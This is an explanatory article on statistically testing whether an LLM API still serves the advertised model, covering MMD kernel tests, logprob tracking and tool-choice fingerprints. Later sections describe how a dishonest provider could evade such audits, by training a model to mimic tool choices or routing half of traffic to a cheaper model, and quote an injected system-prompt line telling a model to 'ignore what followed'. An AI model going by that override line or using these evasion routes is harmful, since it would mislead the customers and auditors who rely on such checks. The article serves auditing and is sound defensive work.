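# Testing Whether an API Still Serves the Same Language Model: Two-Sample Tests, Fingerprints and Change-Point Detection

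## What does it mean for an API to serve the same model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people and companies that build on one send prompts to an application programming interface (API), and a provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer. The provider may be the company that trained the model, as with OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, or a hosting company that serves a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. The user picks a model by name and pays by the amount of text, but cannot see what the provider actually runs.

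An auditor outside the company can still send prompts, collect the answers and test whether they fit the advertised model, or the one served last month. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three groups who depend on the outcome: developers who want to avoid unexpected regressions in their applications, researchers who need to reproduce their experiments, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it.

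### From a prompt to a distribution

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters of English by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. Given a prompt, the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at $T = 1$, and 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%. The server draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

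The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any prompt, the model and its settings define a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each answer is one draw from it. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at $T = 1$. The logprobs in the example are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Some APIs return the logprobs of the most likely tokens along with the text.

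### Endpoints, pins and aliases

An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one named model. Some names are version-pinned, which means the provider commits to serving a fixed version under them. Others are aliases, which the provider redirects from time to time without breaking any commitment. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned name, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a newer model on October 7, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

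A pinned model name doesn't guarantee that the whole system behind it stays the same. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can all change. It tells users who notice odd behavior under a stable name that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing the software that runs it, and said, "Model and model weights are unchanged." In September, it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

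### Sameness as equality of distributions

Was GPT-5.2 the same model after the February speed-up? Judged by its weights, yes. An outsider cannot inspect the weights, however, and a user whose application breaks has little interest in them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore define sameness by output. The auditor chooses a distribution $\pi$ over prompts. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference, the trusted side of the comparison, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the endpoint does. The two are the same if

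$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Under this definition, any difference in the probability of an answer counts as a change, however small and whatever its cause. Chauvin and colleagues adopt it because a systematic shift can spoil an experiment whether it comes from new weights or a new GPU. Differences on prompts outside $\pi$ don't count, so an auditor who sent only text to GPT-6 Sol could not have detected the image bug.

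It also separates three questions that complaints about a "changed" model often conflate. The first is identity, or whether the model is the one the provider claims to serve. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) study this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* as model substitution, where a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it bills for. The second is stability, or whether the endpoint answers as it did before. An endpoint can be stable and still have served the wrong model from its first day. The third is quality, which a test of $P = Q$ does not measure. The September image fix, for example, changed the distribution for the better. Two different distributions can also have equal accuracy on a benchmark, so an unchanged score does not establish that the model is unchanged.

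### References and access

For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the published weights, run them and use the outputs as the reference. This tests identity directly, but the auditor must choose a numerical precision, a prompt format and sampling settings, and a wrong choice will look like the provider's fault. Running the model also takes hardware, and Gao and colleagues point out that most users must rely on third parties for Llama 3.1 405B because of its size. For closed models such as GPT and Claude, the usual reference is a set of earlier samples from the same endpoint. These samples can reveal a change since they were collected, but not whether the endpoint was serving the claimed model at that time.

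The auditor's level of access matters as much. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal states, can check the computation itself, but API customers never have this. Grey-box access means the output text plus some logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request, between 5 and 20 per token. Black-box access means text only, and some of the newest models allow nothing more. OpenAI supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

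*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that infers the serving software and hardware from only the text of answers to chosen prompts. The attacker must already know the model and its system prompt. Accuracy can be much lower with less access, though. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) told GPU types apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy in a white-box setting, but reached at most three times the accuracy of guessing in a black-box setting.

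### What can change behind an unchanged name

Gao and colleagues and Chauvin and colleagues between them name most of the possibilities.

| Part of the service | What it is | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | Fine-tuning, further post-training, a hidden backdoor, a different model altogether |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits that store each weight | Quantization: fewer bits, to run the model more cheaply |
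| Chat template | The markers that separate the user's messages from the model's | A revised or faulty template |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's text | An added or edited instruction |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and related rules for drawing tokens | New defaults, a faulty implementation, a watermark |
| Routing | The choice of which machine, and which copy of the model, answers | A lighter model at peak hours or for some queries |
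| Hardware and software | GPUs and the programs that run on them | New GPU types, drivers or arithmetic routines |

An API's answers can change without anyone deciding to change them. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers without any new model. Answers can also change because of one person's decision. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

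When a provider routes requests to more than one model, the question may not have a yes-or-no answer. If one request in five goes to a cheaper model, the endpoint serves a mixture, and most responses still come from the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of services that pass requests on to other companies' models, treats full substitution, altered configuration and mixed routing as separate cases. For mixed routing, it estimates the share of requests that go to the substitute.

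### Why comparing two answers fails

Under ordinary sampling, the same model will give different answers when sent the same prompt twice, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model has changed. In the three-token example above, two independent draws at $T = 1$ agree with probability $0.665^2 + 0.245^2 + 0.090^2 \approx 0.51$. If every position in a 50-token answer had this probability of agreement, two complete answers would agree with probability $0.51^{50}$, less than one in a hundred trillion. Real text is more predictable, but Gao and colleagues warn that a small sample may contain no duplicate answers.

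Even at temperature 0, where the server always takes the most likely token, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random matched less than 8% of the time.

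The cause starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The order varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines split up sums differently for different batch sizes. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a server may sum a row of four numbers as $(a+b)+(c+d)$ when the row is alone in its batch, and as $((a+b)+c)+d$ in a batch of four rows. The results can differ in their last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users don't control. Many engineers had supposed instead that a GPU's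 parallel cores finish, and so add, in random order. He and Thinking Machines Lab reject this explanation because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives identical bits every time.

Hardware adds to this, because a provider is likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. Logprobs show the effect without any sampling. Chauvin and colleagues sent one-letter prompts to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw each token's logprob fluctuate around an average.

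As a remedy, He and Thinking Machines Lab propose batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The routines are slower, however: a test load on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of their two deterministic versions. Two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the approach, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as an optional beta feature. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests, but about 415 once a single deterministic request joined them. It suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving remains largely confined to debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues instead pad every batch to one fixed size while the model generates.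 They measured 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving, but they don't claim that results are reproducible across GPU types, routine versions or numerical formats.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a `seed` parameter, with which the system makes "a best effort" to repeat its output, and a `system_fingerprint` field that identifies the backend configuration. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* cautioned that answers could vary even when the seed and fingerprint stayed the same. An auditor can log the fingerprint, but must rely on the provider to report it accurately. On most endpoints today, a mismatch between two answers is therefore almost no evidence that the model has changed. It would be stronger evidence on an endpoint known to be deterministic, although a new GPU could also cause a mismatch there.

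### Deciding from samples

The auditor therefore needs many answers from both the reference model and the endpoint, and a rule for judging whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. As an analogy, suppose the reference is a fair coin, and the auditor flips the coin under test 20 times and sees 16 heads.

The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, which here is that this coin is fair too. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 20 flips with probability 0.006, so after seeing 16, the auditor has good reason to doubt that this coin is fair.

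If the decision rule is fixed in advance, the probability of each kind of error can be calculated. For example, an auditor might raise an alarm at 15 or more heads in 20 coin flips. A fair coin will then cause a false alarm, or type I error, 2.1% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that exists. This rule has 80% power against a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, but only 13% against one that lands heads 60% of the time. A negative result from a weak test is therefore little evidence against a small change, and an auditor who reports no difference should always state the size of difference the test could have detected.

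So far the auditor has known the reference distribution exactly. With published weights, the auditor can come close to this by drawing many reference samples. When the reference is an earlier date, there may be only 20 old flips, say with 10 heads, and that count is itself partly luck. A permutation test accounts for this. The auditor pools the 20 old and 20 new flips, 26 of them heads, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of 20 and counts the heads in the second group. If the coin never changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and every deal is as likely as the one that occurred. The second group gets 16 or more heads in 4.8% of deals, which is the p-value. This is about eight times the p-value for the same 16 heads when the reference was known exactly, because the reference is now uncertain too. The test needs no formula for the distribution, which is useful because nobody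 could write one down for a language model's answers. Ordinary batch noise is not a problem either, provided that it affects both sets of samples alike.

Researchers use the ROC AUC to compare two tests without choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of changed coins caught against the share of fair coins falsely flagged as the alarm threshold is lowered, and the AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed coin scores higher than a randomly chosen fair one, with ties counted as half. When the score is the number of heads in 20 flips, the AUC is about 0.98 for the 80% coin and 0.74 for the 60% coin, where 0.5 would be chance. An auditor still has to choose a threshold, because even a false-alarm rate of 2.1% per test becomes a nuisance when the test is repeated every hour.

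## How can a test tell whether two sets of answers come from the same model?

The auditor can count heads when testing coins, but a language model has too many possible answers for a simple count. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than $10^{256}$ ways to combine one of 25 prompts with a 50-token answer. The auditor therefore needs a measure of how far apart two sets of texts are that works even when no text occurs twice.

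Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), an established distance between distributions, and call their method Model Equality Testing. The auditor draws a prompt $x$ from the chosen distribution $\pi$, sends it to the reference, and records the prompt and answer as a pair $z = (x, y)$. $N$ such pairs form the reference sample $D_P$. The auditor then draws another $N$ prompts from $\pi$ and sends them to the endpoint, with the same temperature and length limit, to form $D_Q$. Each sample comes from a joint distribution over prompts and answers, $\pi P$ for the reference and $\pi Q$ for the endpoint. The null hypothesis is that $\pi P = \pi Q$.

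### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function $k(z, z')$ that scores how similar two outputs are. If nothing has changed, an endpoint answer should on average resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other. The MMD adds up the average similarity within each side and subtracts twice the average similarity across the sides:

$$\text{MMD}(\pi P, \pi Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim \pi P}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}_{z,z' \sim \pi Q}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi P,\, z' \sim \pi Q}[k(z,z')]$$

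Every kernel has a feature map $\phi$, which turns an output into a list of numbers so that $k(z,z')$ is the inner product of $\phi(z)$ and $\phi(z')$. The MMD is also the squared distance between the average list for the reference and the average list for the endpoint. Many statisticians use the name for the distance before squaring. The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out. The unsquared MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, among all functions of limited size in the space that the kernel defines.

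A French answer to one prompt and a piece of code for another have no useful similarity to measure, so Gao and colleagues count only pairs of answers to the same prompt:

$$k(z,z') = \mathbf{1}\{x = x'\}\,\tilde{k}(y,y')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{k}$ compares the texts. The auditor doesn't know the true averages and estimates the MMD from the samples:

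$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z \neq z' \in D_P} k(z,z') + \sum_{z \neq z' \in D_Q} k(z,z')\right] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z \in D_P}\sum_{z' \in D_Q} k(z,z')$$

The first two sums leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, because these always give a perfect match and would make each set of answers look more uniform than it is.

### A test with three answers on each side

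Suppose there is one prompt, every answer has two characters, and the kernel is the share of positions where two answers match. The reference gives ab, ab and ac. The endpoint gives ac, ac and ac.

Within the reference, the three pairs score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, an average of 2/3. Within the endpoint, every pair scores 1. Of the nine pairs across the sides, six set ab against ac and score 1/2, and three set ac against ac and score 1, so the average is again 2/3. The estimate is

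$$\tfrac{2}{3} + 1 - 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

To judge whether 1/3 is large, the auditor can run the permutation test from the coin example. The pool contains two ab's and four ac's, and there are 20 ways to split them into two groups of three. In 8 of these, both ab's are in the same group and the estimate is 1/3. In the other 12, each group has one ab and the estimate is −2/9. (An estimate can be negative even though the true MMD cannot.) The p-value is therefore 8/20 = 0.4, which is no evidence of a change.

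With three answers a side, the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1. Even if the reference had always returned ab and the endpoint always ac, 2 of the 20 deals would have been as extreme. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four answers a side, where a complete split gives 2 deals out of 70, or 0.03. If the proportions in the example held with nine answers a side (six ab's and three ac's against nine ac's), the p-value would fall to 0.009.

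When reference answers are plentiful, the auditor can instead simulate the null hypothesis by drawing both samples from the reference, computing the estimate, and repeating this many times to see how often the estimate reaches the observed value. If the reference in the example is known to answer ab two-thirds of the time and ac otherwise, two sets of three answers give an estimate of 1/3 or more with probability 136/729, or about 0.19. Gao and colleagues ran most of their tests with 1,000 simulated values, drawn from 15,000 answers per prompt that they had collected from the full-precision models. Permutation needs no extra answers but may lose some power, though they found similar power when they repeated the main experiments with permutation on two models.

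*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the permutation test holds its false-alarm rate at the chosen level. However, the test takes computing time because every shuffle requires a new estimate. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version without shuffling that runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ in power.

### What different kernels can see

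The validity of the test does not depend on the kernel, but its power does. Gao and colleagues compare three main candidates.

| Kernel | Formula | Score of ab with ac | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $\mathbf{1}\{y = y'\}$ | 0 | Identical answers |
| All-substrings | $\sum_s n_s(y)\,n_s(y')$ | 1 | Shared strings of any length, anywhere in the answer |
| Hamming | $\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$ | 1 | The same token at the same position |

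In the table, $n_s(y)$ is the number of times the string $s$ occurs in $y$. The worked example used the Hamming kernel divided by the length of the answers. This division changes the estimate but not the p-value.

The one-hot and all-substrings kernels are universal, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With enough samples, a test using either kernel will detect any difference, but ten answers per prompt is far from enough. If no answer occurs twice, every one-hot score is 0, so the estimate is 0 for the real samples and for every shuffle, and the p-value is 1 whatever the endpoint is serving. The one-hot test detected 4-bit quantization only 4% to 6% of the time on prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, compared with 77% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks that leave less room for variation. The all-substrings kernel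 gives partial credit for shared substrings, so it can provide information even when the answers differ, but it was so slow that Gao and colleagues cut the number of simulated values from 1,000 to 100.

The Hamming kernel is fast and also gives partial credit, but it is not universal. Its feature map records which token stands at each position, so the average over many answers shows how often each token occurs at each position, but not which tokens occur together. For example, one model might answer "Paris France" half the time and "Rome Italy" half the time, while another answers "Paris Italy" half the time and "Rome France" half the time. Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero, even though the models never give the same answer. The one-hot MMD is 1.

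Real changes to a model rarely leave the frequencies at every position untouched, so Gao and colleagues still prefer this kernel. Alignment is a bigger practical problem, because one extra token at the start shifts every later token and makes two nearly identical answers look unrelated. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* when they tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's inference service. The Hamming test flagged the endpoint in every trial because the service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged only 21% of trials, compared with 14% for the same model on a different GPU of their own. The missing space was a real difference if sameness means equal distributions, but few customers would say it made the endpoint a different model.

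Gao and colleagues also tested a kernel that counts edits instead of mismatched positions, so that one inserted token counts as a single edit. The kernel is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of edits that turn one answer into the other. It did worse than the Hamming kernel, with 15% power against a 4-bit Llama-3 8B, compared with 93% for Hamming. This is probably because the exponential shrinks so fast. Two answers 20 edits apart score about two billionths, so the kernel behaves almost like the one-hot kernel.

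### How much the test detects

To measure power, Gao and colleagues altered models and checked how often the test detected the change. They used five open models current in 2024: Mistral 7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. The reference was each model at full precision, 32 bits per weight. The altered versions stored the weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text later. The prompts were 25 snippets of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model continued each for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% and repeated everything with ten different sets of prompts.

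With ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each side, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. No other test in the comparison did as well with so few samples. The Hamming test also worked best on long answers. The classical tests, which count exact matches, gained a little power as the length limit rose from 1 token to 5, but had lost most of their power by 50.

The test's power differs greatly between models, which the median does not show. The table below gives the power in percent, first for token-by-token comparison and then for character-by-character comparison.

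| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93 / 38 | 79 / 30 | 100 / 62 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 / 100 | 8 / 7 | 62 / 32 |
| Llama-3 70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 57 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 54 / 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 / 44 | 30 / 15 | 72 / 23 |

The test nearly always detects an 8-bit Llama-3.1 70B, but it detects an 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. In a separate test on Google's Gemma-2 9B, it missed even 4-bit weights 88% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that the test's power on one model will hold for another.

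The character-by-character numbers matter because APIs often return text rather than tokens, and because models with different vocabularies have no tokens in common to compare. An answer of 50 tokens becomes a string of up to about 1,000 characters, and Gao and colleagues attribute the lost power to the much larger space of possible answers this creates. Misalignment probably contributes too, since one longer word shifts every character after it. More samples restored the power for Llama-3 8B, which rose to 96% or more against all three alterations at 50 answers per prompt.

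The test performed well except against 16-bit weights, where its power started low and rose slowly as samples accumulated, while other tests eventually reached 100%. It does poorly here because its kernel is not universal, and the difference between 16 and 32 bits seems to lie mostly in something other than the frequencies at each position. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the auditor wants to detect 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues accepted them as faithful when they later audited 31 commercial Llama endpoints.

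Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, was easy to detect. When Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, the test had more than 50% power after one pass through the data, which made only 42 small updates to the weights. This was true even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so auditors don't have to guess what a provider trained on. A wrong temperature was even easier to detect, and the test distinguished temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5 from 1 at least 97% of the time.

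The test detected a swap to a model from another family 100% of the time, even when it compared answers character by character. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. With Llama-3.1 70B as the reference, the test detected a switch to the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B only 53% of the time, less often than it detected a quantized copy of the 70B model.

The choice of prompts also affects the result in ways that are hard to predict. With 25 English snippets, power was 49% against 4-bit weights and 11% against 8-bit weights. With 25 French or 25 Spanish snippets, it was 100% against both. Gao and colleagues did not find that open-ended tasks were harder to test than constrained ones. An auditor who doesn't know which prompts will be sensitive is better off using a mix.

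Zhu and colleagues got weaker results under different conditions. They drew prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, capped answers at 30 tokens, and sent only 100 queries to the endpoint per test. The dishonest provider could substitute another model's answers for some or all of the originals, and they scored each test by its average power as the substituted share rose from 0 to 100%. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. Against 8-bit weights, the Hamming test scored 0.04 for Gemma-2 9B and 0.09 for Mistral 7B. Against 4-bit weights, it scored between 0.21 and 0.63, depending on the model.

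Their own test, which ranks each answer by the probabilities that the reference assigns to its tokens, scored somewhat higher on the 4-bit models and no better on those two 8-bit models. The comparison isn't quite even, because their test spread its 100 queries over 100 prompts and used 100 reference answers for each, while the Hamming test used 10 prompts with 10 answers from each side. Gao and colleagues had found that using more prompts increases power. Still, both tests failed on the 8-bit models, so the choice of test cannot be the whole explanation.

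### Comparing word counts and sentiment

The Hamming test reports a distance when it raises an alarm, but it doesn't describe what changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduces each answer to a few numbers that a person can interpret. These include the word count, the number of words with more than six letters, a measure of vocabulary range, and a sentiment score from −1 for the most negative text to +1 for the most positive. Another is perplexity, which measures how poorly GPT-2, an older model, predicts the text.

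For each feature, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of values. Let $F_1(t)$ be the share of old answers with a value of at most $t$, and $F_2(t)$ the same share for new answers. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

If 30% of the old answers and 50% of the new ones have at most 100 words, then $D$ for the word count is at least 0.2. Since $D$ depends on the whole distribution, it can reveal a change in spread even when the average stays the same.

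Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test can produce one by chance. Dima and colleagues try two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests and reports a change if any p-value falls below this lower threshold. Fisher's method combines $k$ p-values into a single statistic, $-2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$, which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom if the null hypothesis holds and the tests are independent. They apply Fisher's method to word count, sentiment and vocabulary range, which they describe as only arguably independent.

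In one study, researchers asked five OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each. OpenAI retired four of these models in January 2024. The researchers compared perplexity between two halves of the same model's texts and found no p-value below 0.23, but when they compared each model with the next more capable one, every p-value was practically zero. Simple features worked about as well as elaborate ones. Word count and the number of long words separated the models reliably with 8,800 texts in each sample, though the count of common verbs was not reliable at any sample size.

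A provider might switch models while the auditor is still collecting answers, so Dima and colleagues also compared mixtures of text from two models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count distinguished 97% of pairs of mixtures whose shares differed by 3 percentage points, but none that differed by 2. With 22,000, it distinguished 84% at 2 points and none at 1. The number of long words, which was reliable on unmixed text, failed even at 10 points. Both ways of combining features distinguished every pair at 4 points with 11,000 texts and at 3 points with 22,000, so an auditor who can't tell in advance which feature will be sensitive loses little sensitivity by using them all.

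In another experiment they added one sentence to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B and generated 3,000 book reviews. The sentence told the model to ignore what followed and then said, "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever." A second version said "brightest and happiest" instead. Individual reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad sentence and to 0.48 with the happy one. The test distinguished both versions from the original prompt, with p-values below $10^{-24}$. However, an auditor who guessed the added instruction from the direction of the shift would have got the second one wrong.

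These tests use thousands of answers, whereas Gao and colleagues used 250. They also miss any change that doesn't affect the chosen features, such as when a model starts giving wrong facts in answers of the same length and tone.

### Comparing the tools an agent chooses

With each of these methods, a provider's system prompt can set off the alarm even if the model is the right one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tries to avoid this by looking at what a model does rather than how it writes. More and more models work as agents that call tools, such as a function that sends an email or creates a calendar event. Some services return only the tool call and no text.

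One test offers the model several tools that do the same job. For example, a prompt asks it to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2 p.m., and the tools are `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` and `book_calendar_event`, with identical descriptions. Any of them would work, so the choice reflects habits from training. The test shuffles the tools before each query because a model might otherwise just pick the first. The standard version has 20 such situations with 50 queries each. A reply without a tool call, or with a garbled one, counts as a choice of its own.

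The kernel is the one-hot kernel, which did so badly on text. It works here because a situation has only about four to six possible outcomes, so 50 queries produce plenty of exact matches. It is also universal, so no difference in the choices is invisible in principle. The MMD estimate becomes very simple. Let $\varphi^R$ list the shares of all the reference's choices and $\varphi^S$ those of the suspect endpoint:

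$$T = \|\varphi^R - \varphi^S\|^2$$

If the reference chooses three email tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the endpoint chooses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, that situation contributes $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$ before scaling for the number of situations. The p-value comes from 1,000 permutations that shuffle answers only within a situation, so they never swap a calendar choice with an email choice. After an alarm, the auditor can check which situations contributed most.

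Wang and colleagues compared 36 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with one another. The tool test told apart all 630 pairs and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. The text-based tests of Gao and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues also told apart all 630 pairs, but the Zhu test raised two false alarms. The tool test also made no mistakes on nine OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It needs a fair number of queries per situation. With 20 situations, it told apart 66% of pairs at 5 queries each and 94% at 10. Tripling the situations to 60 at 5 queries each raised the share only to 69%.

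The tests differed most when Wang and colleagues changed the system prompt but not the weights. They ran five small models with each of three system prompts: a single space, a short standard sentence, and about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Over these 15 cases, the tool test flagged a change once (7%), the Hamming test 10 times (67%) and the rank-based test 8 times (53%). The single space triggered the Hamming test for three of the five models.

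Wang and colleagues count all of these alarms as false positives. The model had not been swapped, but a system prompt changes the distribution of answers, which the Hamming test is meant to detect. The tool test is better suited to checking whether the model is the same. Fifteen cases on five small models are too few to estimate the rates very precisely. With a longer prompt that set rules for calling tools, the tool test raised false alarms for two of six models.

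The tool test also misses some changes that an auditor may want to know about. When Wang and colleagues served Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights, both text-based tests detected the change but the tool test did not, although it did detect a 4-bit Llama-3.1 8B. None of the three tests detected 8-bit versions of either model.

Wang and colleagues also tested ways a provider could cheat. A small Qwen model that they trained to copy a larger one's tool choices passed on the situations it had trained on ($p = 1.00$) but failed on new ones ($p = 0.013$), so an auditor should keep some situations secret and replace them regularly. Mixing two models is harder to counter. The test detected the switch when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o on 60% of requests, but not on 50%. They conclude that a provider must serve the real model for a substantial fraction of requests to evade the test, which limits the gain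 from cheating. But a provider who can send half its traffic to a cheaper model and still pass may find that gain large enough.

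## What do token probabilities add to the test?

An auditor who sees only text has to estimate a model's probabilities by counting. Suppose an update lowers the probability that an answer starts with a particular token from 36.8% to 33.3%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting that change by counting takes about 2,900 answers from each version for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the API returned the probabilities, and they never fluctuated, one answer from each version would be enough.

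Some APIs return logprobs. For an open-weight model, the auditor can also run a trusted copy and compute the probability it assigns to each token in the endpoint's answer, which works even if the API returns only text.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. The auditor sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output and records the logprobs of the $k$ most probable tokens. The auditor does this $N$ times for the reference, usually the same endpoint at an earlier date, and $N$ times for the endpoint today. These logprobs don't depend on which token the server draws, so sampling adds no noise.

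Batching and GPU changes still make the logprobs fluctuate, so checking whether two lists of them are equal would raise constant false alarms. The method instead treats each list as one draw from a distribution and compares averages.

Because the API returns only the top $k$, a token near the cutoff may be in one list and missing from the next. Its logprob can't be higher than the lowest one in the list, so the auditor fills the gap with that lowest value. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sides:

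$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of distinct tokens across all $2N$ lists, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ for the reference and the endpoint.

In the invented example below, the API returns two logprobs per request, and the auditor makes three requests on each date. The values in parentheses are filled in.

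| Request | Hello | X | The |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | −1.00 | −1.50 | (−1.50) |
| Old 2 | −1.02 | −1.48 | (−1.48) |
| Old 3 | −0.98 | (−1.52) | −1.52 |
| New 1 | −1.10 | −1.40 | (−1.40) |
| New 2 | −1.12 | −1.38 | (−1.38) |
| New 3 | −1.08 | −1.42 | (−1.42) |

The old averages are −1.00, −1.50 and −1.50, and the new ones are −1.10, −1.40 and −1.40, so $S = 0.10$. For "Hello", this is the same drop from 36.8% to 33.3% as before. A permutation test then compares this $S$ with the values from all 20 ways to split the six rows into two groups of three. Only the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped give an $S$ of 0.10 or more, so the p-value is 0.1, the lowest possible with three requests a side. With ten a side there are 184,756 splits, and if again only those two reached the observed $S$, the p-value would be about 0.00001. An auditor would normally try only a random sample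 of the splits.

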